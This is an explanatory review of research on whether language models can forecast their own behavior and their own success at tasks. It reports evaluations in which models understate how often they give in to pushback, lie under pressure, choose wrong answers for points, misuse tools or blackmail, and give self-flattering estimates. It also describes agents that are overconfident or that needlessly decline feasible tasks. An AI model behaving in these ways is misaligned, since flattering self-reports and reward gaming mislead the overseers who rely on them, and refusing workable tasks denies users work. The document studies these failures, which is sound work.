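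Blandfort and Pawar built their study around a comparison Gondil did not make, between a model's forecasts of its own behavior and an outsider's forecasts of it. They used nine evaluations and measured how each model behaved under a range of conditions. In their evaluation of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, each condition is an exam subject, and they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. Other evaluations measured demographic bias, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, and breaking company policy while working as an airline's booking agent.

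The researchers then asked each model a question such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you do it?" A model that predicts its own behavior well should give higher numbers for the conditions in which it misbehaves more. They scored the answers by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that gave the same number for every condition also scored 0.

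The table shows the average correlations across the evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small and medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
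| Model's answer about itself, after seeing its rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer, after seeing those same rates | +0.28 |
| Model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of the other models | +0.53 |

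More information improved the predictions, but asking a model specifically about itself did not. When a model had seen the items, its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behavior at least as well as its answers about itself. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better still, although averaging also reduces noise.

Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every model's record. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, they should have fit the model's own behavior much better than other models' behavior. With the items in view, the answers correlated +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also had six of the models read one another's records. The models predicted their own later behavior from their own records no better than they predicted another model's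 behavior from that model's record.

Low correlations would reveal little about self-knowledge if every model followed the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the share of reliable variation in a model's rates that the average of the other models did not explain. This share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, since the same subjects are hard for most models, but about 97% for policy violations by the airline agent, where self-knowledge could have helped a great deal. Yet even after seeing the items, models' answers about themselves correlated only +0.11 with their violation rates. This result is less certain than those for exam questions because the evaluation had only seven test conditions per model and showed the model only the start of each interaction.

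Some of the models' knowledge may still have been about themselves. After controlling for the average behavior of other models, a model's answers based on the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with its own behavior. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge because, as Blandfort and Pawar warn, the correlation could also come from the model reading the items in a way that isn't reflected in the other models' average.

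### Self-flattering answers

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models' estimates from a description were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the exam, where a high rate means good performance, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

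The table compares each kind of answer, based only on a description, with how the models behaved. Negative numbers mean the estimates were too low.

| Evaluation | Answer about itself | Answer about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 points | +5 points |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
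| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | −33 | −17 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

Models' answers about themselves can be flattering and still be more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. When models could earn points by choosing wrong answers, their estimates of how often they would do so were only 2 points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar still recommend asking about AI agents in general, because the errors are less biased overall. When models had seen the items, their general estimates were 2 points too low on average, compared with 9 points too low for estimates about themselves. But the general average combines large errors in both directions, such as 28 points too high for lying and 19 points too low for misusing tools. The typical error was about the same for both questions, at 23 or 24 points, so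 neither is reliable enough for a company that needs to know how often its assistant will lie.

The models may not have known how they behave, or they may have been unwilling to admit it. To help tell these apart, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, not which ones. The experimenters ask about the list with and without the sensitive behavior, and use the difference between the counts to estimate its rate. These estimates did not correlate with what the models did. When Blandfort and Pawar reworded the question in slang and added that models do this all the time, only one model gave an informative answer about misusing tools.

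Other results suggest that a model's answer depends on how bad the behavior sounds. When told in the question that the test was about choosing wrong answers for points, a Gemini model gave an average estimate of 0% for how often it would do so, down from 75%, and a DeepSeek model gave 8%, down from 44%. The models had more information about the test, but their estimates were less useful. A model's statement that it "would not" do something is therefore little reassurance, especially when it is clear from the question which answer would look bad.

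### How refusal forecasts can be accurate without self-knowledge

The refusal results don't conflict with these findings, because most of Gondil's requests were easy to classify. Gondil reports that the models refused only 0.3% of the requests labeled "borderline" and 57% of those labeled "likely harmful". Suppose a model refused at these rates, answered everything milder and refused everything clearly harmful. A rule that forecasts refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time for that model. This matches Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, and the rule requires no knowledge of any particular model.

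Calibration can also be good without privileged access. Suppose two companies' assistants each receive the same 100 chemistry requests. Both answer the 60 about schoolwork and refuse the 30 about nerve agents. The other 10 are harder to judge, and the cautious assistant refuses 8 while the permissive one refuses 2. Neither assistant has information about which kind it is, so both give their estimates for a typical assistant, which are refusal probabilities of 0 for schoolwork, 1 for nerve agents and 0.5 for the rest.

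Both assistants have an ECE of 0.03, because their forecasts are wrong by 30 percentage points on 10% of requests and exactly right on the others. Their AUROC is above 0.99. Yet their forecasts are identical, so they give no information about how the two assistants differ. If the companies tested only the 10 hard requests, the ECE would be 0.3. Blandfort and Pawar's test is closer to this harder test, because it requires a model to predict how its rates differ between similar situations.

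Correlation can miss accurate forecasts too. When Blandfort and Pawar described the tool-misuse test to the models, all of them replied that they would never misuse the tools. GPT-5.5 never did under any of the test conditions, so its forecast was perfectly calibrated on this test. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these results out of the averages because a correlation is undefined when the behavior never varies. The same reply was badly wrong for most of the other models, and an outsider who saw only the replies couldn't have told which models were describing themselves correctly.

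Forecasts about internal states raise a similar problem. In experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the sentence did as well as the model or better, so the model could have succeeded without access to its activations. When the researchers assigned the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its group, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the larger group.

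Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts that different models answer differently and by comparing each model with a well-informed outsider. Their results are therefore better evidence of privileged access than Gondil's, even though their models were right less than half the time. The access seems limited to properties of short answers that a model can compute before it starts writing. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that a property of one answer may be present in the computation that produces it, but a rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation, so a model can't find that rate by simulating one response.

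This explanation is incomplete, because models also showed no advantage when they saw the exact test items one at a time. Two differences from Binder and colleagues' experiment may matter. Many of the items involve several turns of conversation, and the models were not trained to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can improve narrow self-predictions but also changes the behavior. Naphade and colleagues' results suggest that an advantage can exist without training, but how much of it comes from privileged access will be unclear until someone gives the other models the target's record.

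*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites a negative result from an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Causes of behavior and newer models

Models also have trouble predicting how a change to a prompt would affect them. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short computer program. After the experimenters renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. To predict this change, the model would have to know that the original names had misled it. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026),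 in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested models on such questions and found some skill but also systematic mistakes, even on simple questions. Reinforcement learning improved the models' answers, though the improvement may not have come from access to their own decision process.

Larger models have not shown clearly better self-knowledge. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation for direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for the smaller models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three larger models, but it improved their answers about AI agents in general just as much.

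Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies in *AgentHabit*. They observed how AI agents carried out 86 tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified their behavior in 23 ways, including when they ask questions and whether they state their assumptions. They then asked 14 models to choose the description that best fitted their usual behavior. On average, the models chose their most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

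| Model | Habits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% |

With only 23 habits, each one changes a model's score by more than 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The models' habits also overlap a great deal, so a model could beat random guessing just by describing a typical AI agent. The study did not include a question about AI agents in general, which would have shown how much of the 50.9% was self-knowledge. None of these studies tested the newer models that developers have since released.

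## How well language models predict their own success at tasks

An assistant that forecasts a refusal can make the forecast true by refusing. It has much less control over whether it succeeds at a task, such as fixing a software bug, because that depends on its ability and on how hard the bug is. A forecast of success or failure affects the outcome mainly by influencing whether and how the assistant attempts the task.

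Suppose an assistant declines every task on which it forecasts less than a 50% chance of success. The forecast "I won't complete this task" then comes true for every task the assistant declines, even the easy ones. A forecast of the assistant's chance of success if it tried would be more useful.

Misjudging a task can also waste effort. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes agents that gather as much context as they can before making a simple find-and-replace edit on a personal website. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep working on an impossible task when they lack a capability it requires. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often do this, and that working until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early.

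Research on language models' predictions of their own success goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Each model then attempted the tasks separately, without seeing its forecasts. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason might have solved the task before making its forecast.

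Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average forecast was higher than its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied newer models that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. It also attempted the task 32 separate times, which gives a good estimate of its true chance.

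| Model | Success rate, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were more overconfident than the much stronger GLM-5.2. Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer of the easier tasks than Tmax-9B but forecast a slightly higher success rate on them, about 80%. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

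Some forecasts did not reflect the difference in ability between models. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on one task, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once. The second pair of forecasts fits each model's ability well, but two examples can't show how often forecasts reflect such differences.

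Asking a model how well it will do on a whole set of cases seems to be less informative than looking at its answers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 316 tasks that involved predicting facts about people and other cases from tables of data. The models' ratings of their own skill were relatively unreliable, and the distribution of their predictions was a better guide to their performance. This distribution can be examined without knowing the correct answers. For example, a model that gives almost the same prediction for every person probably can't tell them apart.

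### Forecasts during and after the work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its forecasts should improve. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems to fix, with up to 70 commands per problem. After every command, each model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures in the forecast they made after submitting their work than in their first forecast. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, which improved their forecasts at first, but their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they would fail too. Models that reasoned before responding did no better than those that didn't.

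*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a separate instance of the same model to estimate the chance of success. Before the attempt, this instance could read the code but not run it. After the attempt, it could also see the proposed fix. In a third condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the fix before giving its estimate. The table shows the results for 100 difficult software tasks.

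| Model and success rate | When it judged | Average forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
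| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the models were less well calibrated after the work than before it. Their ECE values support this only for GPT-5.2-Codex. Gemini 3 Pro was better calibrated afterward, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about the same. All three models had lower AUROC values after the work, meaning they were worse at separating successes from failures, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Seeing the finished work did not clearly help.

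One possible reason is that a fix can look convincing without working. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

Telling the models to look for bugs improved calibration in all three cases, but they didn't necessarily get better at spotting failures. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by an average of 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 points for fixes that didn't. The other two models lowered their estimates more for the failed fixes, which suggests they found some real problems, although these differences weren't significant either. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.01, by statistically rescaling its ordinary estimates.

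The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success partway through attempts. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so the drop was of little use as a warning of failure.

The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked. In that experiment, the model doing the work also made the forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate instance to make them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticize it. This could explain why the results differed, but the two experiments also used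 different models and tasks.

### Training agents on their own outcomes

Developers can also train an agent to forecast better by comparing its forecasts with what happened. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded it for succeeding and for forecasting accurately, as measured by the Brier score.

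Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without making the agent noticeably worse at the tasks. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

A simple shift like this doesn't change AUROC, but AUROC can be misleading in a different way. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It forecasts 0.9 for every easy attempt and 0.1 for every hard one. Hathidara calls the AUROC across all attempts the pooled AUROC. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 81 pairs and the same forecast in 18, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. But the agent can't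 tell which easy attempt will fail or which hard attempt will succeed. Within each task, all the forecasts are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

When an agent makes a forecast at every step, differences in the length of attempts can also inflate the pooled AUROC. The untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones, so failed attempts must have lasted about four times as long on average as successful ones. A forecaster could therefore do well just by lowering its forecast at each step. In a related experiment with recorded attempts, Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the model's output had an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, compared with 0.68 for the trained model's forecasts.

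Looking only at the first step removes the effect of attempt length. Training raised the pooled AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But among attempts at the same task, the AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 and was never clearly different from chance. The agent had learned to recognize from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

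This limitation matters little for deciding whether to start a task. All attempts at a task begin in the same situation, so the best forecast before the first action is the agent's success rate on that task. The limitation matters more when an agent is deciding whether to give up on an attempt that is going badly. Over the first three steps in ALFWorld, training didn't measurably improve the agent's ability to distinguish between attempts at the same task. This comparison used at most 13 tasks, though, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

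In a second text-based environment, TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks and found that stated confidence separated correct from incorrect attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74, even with question difficulty held constant.

### When to attempt a task

If failure is costly, an agent should attempt a task only when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. If p is the probability of success, this means attempting when

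p × gain > (1 − p) × loss,

or equivalently when p is above loss/(gain + loss). Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success but would succeed only 50% of the time, and that success earns $1. The table shows what happens with different losses for failure.

| Loss | Minimum p | Expected profit at p = 0.8 | True expected profit | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.33 | $0.70 | $0.25 | Attempts, correctly |
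| $1 | 0.50 | $0.60 | $0 | Attempts, breaks even |
| $3 | 0.75 | $0.20 | −$1.00 | Attempts, wrongly |
| $5 | 0.83 | −$0.20 | −$2.00 | Declines, correctly |

The agent's overconfidence leads to a bad decision only when the minimum p is between 0.5 and 0.8, which here means a loss between $1 and $4. Whether the same forecast does harm therefore depends on the task.

Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. It had access to its earlier results. For most models, the tasks came from a set of 271 that all of those models could solve and 193 that none could. The researchers used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would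 earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior after failures, and its average profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's profits rose because it became more selective. By the fifth contract, it was accepting contracts only about half the time, though it hadn't become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell only slightly and were still too high on average. With equal gains and losses, an agent following the rule would accept any contract with a forecast above 50%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down many of these. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. The model would have behaved the same way if it had learned to discount its own forecasts. A model could also have done well without any special knowledge of itself, because nearly all the tasks could be solved either by every model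 or by none.

All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own forecasts. For each amount of money a model had earned so far, a single cutoff in its forecast correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline. However, each model wrote its forecast immediately before deciding, so it may have chosen partly to be consistent with that forecast.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a less favorable conclusion by varying the penalty for wrong answers. Models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the test. The minimum confidence for answering should therefore have risen from 9% to 99%, but the models hardly abstained more often as the penalty grew. Barkan and colleagues' experiment kept the stakes fixed,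 so an agent that always uses the same cutoff would look rational there but not in this experiment.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The model would have scored 0 by never answering, but it lost points even with the correct rule because it was overconfident.

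Stated confidence may also partly reflect what a model has decided to do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's confidence is more closely related to whether it will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

### Tasks the agent declines

When an agent declines a task, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Its record therefore shows its calibration only on the tasks it attempted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court doesn't learn whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

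Suppose a company gives its assistant 1,000 tasks. Each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, so the assistant attempts only the tasks where it forecasts a chance of success above 0.5.

| Forecast | Tasks | Decision | Observed successes | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | Attempts | 480 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 400 | Declines | Unknown | 0.60 |

The assistant looks perfectly calibrated to the company, with a calibration score of K = 0. If the company could see all the outcomes, K would be 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036. The assistant also forgoes an expected profit of $80, an average of 20 cents on each of the 400 tasks it declines.

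If the assistant had been too confident, the company would have noticed its failures. An underconfident assistant declines the tasks that would show it could succeed, like the agent that never took the $10 bill. An agent can therefore learn from feedback on attempted tasks to decline more often, but that feedback gives it no direct evidence that it should attempt the tasks it has been declining.

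Retraining on the observed outcomes can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example involving two kinds of case, both of which always succeed. The model can raise its forecast for one kind only by lowering its forecast for the other, and it accepts only the kind with the higher forecast. Retraining therefore uses only successes from the accepted kind, which raises that kind's forecast as far as possible and lowers the other's. As a result, the model rejects 90% of all cases, though they would all have succeeded.

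Missing outcomes can also distort the results for forecasts whose outcomes the company does observe. Suppose the assistant forecasts 0.6 for 100 tasks, 50 with a true success rate of 0.9 and 50 with a rate of 0.3. The forecast is calibrated for the whole group. But if a manager removes the 50 harder tasks before the assistant starts, it will succeed on about 90% of the rest and appear underconfident. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found the same effect in simulations of medical predictions. It recovered the true calibration by giving more weight to the kinds of case whose outcomes were less likely to be recorded. This method can't work for a kind of case whose outcomes are never recorded.

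The remedy is again exploration, in which the agent attempts a random sample of the tasks it would otherwise decline. Computer scientists have studied this as the apple tasting problem, in which a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm that tastes a random selection of the apples it expects to be bad. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues likewise show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a lender with a fixed cutoff may never get the data it needs to correct its mistakes, and recommend making some decisions at random.

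If the company forces attempts on a random 5% of the 400 declined tasks, the assistant will try 20 of them and succeed at about 12. If its forecast of 0.3 were correct, it would succeed at only about 6, and the chance of 12 or more successes would be about 0.5%. Twelve successes would therefore be strong evidence that the forecast is too low, but the resulting estimate of 60% would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. To estimate the success rate for all 1,000 tasks, the company should count each forced attempt 20 times, since it represents 20 declined tasks, which gives (480 + 20 × 12)/1,000 = 72%.

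The assistant should make its forecast before anyone decides whether to force an attempt, so that the decision can't influence the forecast. The company also has to choose at random which declined tasks to force, because the results would be too favorable if employees picked the ones that looked promising. And the assistant has to try as hard as it would on a task it had accepted, since failures caused by low effort would seem to confirm its low forecasts.

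The company can't permanently stop sampling after correcting the forecasts, because the assistant and its tasks may change. Wei (2020) studied a simpler setting without such changes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* and found that even there, the policy with the best long-run average reward always keeps some chance of accepting a case.

Forced attempts cost money when the low forecasts are right. If the assistant really had a 30% chance of success on the declined tasks, the 20 forced attempts would lose $8 on average. That is a small loss compared with the $80 the company could be missing, but forcing an attempt that might delete a customer's database would be reckless. The company could run such attempts on a copy of the system instead. Similarly, Barkan and colleagues tested the models on the programming tasks separately, so they knew whether a model would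 have succeeded on the contracts it declined.

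## What happens when a model's prediction stays in its context

Most of the experiments on refusals and other behavior kept the model's forecast out of the conversation in which the model acted. In ordinary use, a forecast often stays in the model's context, which is the text the model reads each time it produces another word. If an assistant writes "I'll probably decline this" and then handles the request, it reads that sentence as it produces everything that follows. The theory of visible forecasts describes what happens if the forecast changes the model's behavior, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Psychologists began studying a similar question about people in 1980.

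### People who predict their own behavior

In an experiment by Steven Sherman, people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports that 49% said they would. When later asked to do it, 31% of the predictors agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. The predicted rate was 45 percentage points higher than the rate among people who had made no prediction, but only 18 points higher than the predictors' own rate.

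Greenwald and colleagues tested whether asking people to predict if they will vote makes them more likely to do so. On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, they telephoned 60 students and asked a random 32 of them whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and 28 of them (88%) voted or later said they had, compared with 18 of the other 28 (64%). The difference was barely statistically significant, and a similar experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could easily have been due to chance.

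Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with people more representative of American voters and found no evidence that predicting whether they would vote made people more likely to do so. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, note that this replication used identical procedures and a sample nearly ten times as large as the original's.

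Psychologists now study the wider question–behavior effect, any change in behavior caused by asking people about it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect this size would raise the share to about 60%. Asking people to predict their behavior had an effect of 0.29, while asking about their intentions had one of 0.12, which wasn't clearly different from zero. Questions about risky or undesirable behavior had almost no effect on average.

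In a later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) found an average effect of only 0.06 across 43 randomized trials, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to between 52% and 53%. They also found signs that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. The estimate was −0.02 in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. The 43 trials used many kinds of health questionnaires, so they are weaker evidence about predictions in particular.

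Nearly all this research compares people who answered a question with people who didn't. It doesn't show whether someone who forecasts 30% would have behaved differently if they had forecast 70%, which is what the response function f describes. The question may influence people by reminding them of something they think they should do, whatever number they give.

### One conversation or two

Experimenters can remove the question and the answer from a language model's context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports such an experiment with 11 models and four tasks. Each model filled in a questionnaire about a specific task and then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

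- **Sycophancy:** The model judged a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and judged the dilemma again. The experimenters measured how often it changed its answer.
- **Honesty:** The model answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again after reviewing each answer.
- **Risk-taking:** The model played a card game in which each extra card could bring a reward or a penalty.
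- **Implicit bias:** The model sorted words in a test designed to detect stereotyped associations.

Each model did each task under 54 conditions, which combined 27 settings, such as different system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads first), with two versions of the questionnaire. For sycophancy, one version asked about using independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. A positive correlation means that the model behaved more like the questionnaire's description in conditions where it had endorsed that description more strongly.

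| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The last two columns compare each model with itself across the two arrangements. For sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly stable, as expected, because the questionnaire came first in both arrangements. But how often a model gave way in a condition with the questionnaire in view was, on average, uncorrelated with how often it gave way in that condition without the questionnaire. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation was −0.96, so the conditions where it gave way most with the questionnaire were the ones where it gave way least without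 it.

Stereotyped word-sorting hardly changed between the arrangements, which suggests that it depends much more on the model's training than on the conversation. In both arrangements, models tended to sort the words in a more stereotyped way when they had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

The honesty result is less relevant to self-forecasts than it looks, because its correlations use the model's attitude toward expressing well-calibrated confidence, which may correlate with the model's behavior without being a forecast of it. The correlations for the other three tasks use the model's stated intentions.

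The experiment shows that something in the shared conversation changed how sycophantic the models were, but it doesn't show that their own answers did. A questionnaire about deferring to others may make a model both more likely to say it will defer and more likely to defer. The model's answers would then correlate with its behavior even if they had no influence on it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gives the same warning and describes its results as correlation, not causation. To isolate the effect of the answers, an experimenter would have to keep the questionnaire the same and change only the answers.

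The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations between self-report and behavior when the two were in separate conversations. When the self-report stayed in context, Llama's correlation rose from +0.38 to +0.66, but Claude's fell slightly, from +0.75 to +0.65, so keeping a self-report in context doesn't always bring behavior closer to it.

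The sycophancy result is a warning for companies that test their assistants. If a company asks its assistant how it will respond to pressure and then applies the pressure in the same conversation, the answers may seem to predict the behavior. This agreement could disappear once the assistant is in use, because real users don't begin with a questionnaire. The paper therefore recommends using separate conversations for the prediction and the behavior in safety tests. With that arrangement, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-predictions had almost no relation to their behavior.

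A later experiment suggests that a model's self-reports and behavior may differ partly because they depend on largely different internal features, at least for risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, changed the internal activations of four open models while the models answered questionnaires or played risk-taking games, always in separate conversations. Changes based on descriptions of risk-taking personalities clearly affected self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but affected behavior in none of 40. Changes based on the models' own choices in the games affected behavior in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on self-reports. Combining the two kinds of change often made a model report more risk-taking while taking less risk, or the reverse. If self-reports and behavior also depend on different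 features outside risk-taking, a shared conversation may be the main thing that makes them agree.

### How one answer changes the next

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models yes/no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it, either "Yes" or "No", and then asked a different question about the same subject. The two versions of the conversation were identical except for that first answer, a single token (a word or part of a word), so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

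Armstrong measured the second answer by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The coupling κ between the two questions is

κ = (log-odds of "yes" after a first answer of "Yes") − (log-odds of "yes" after a first answer of "No").

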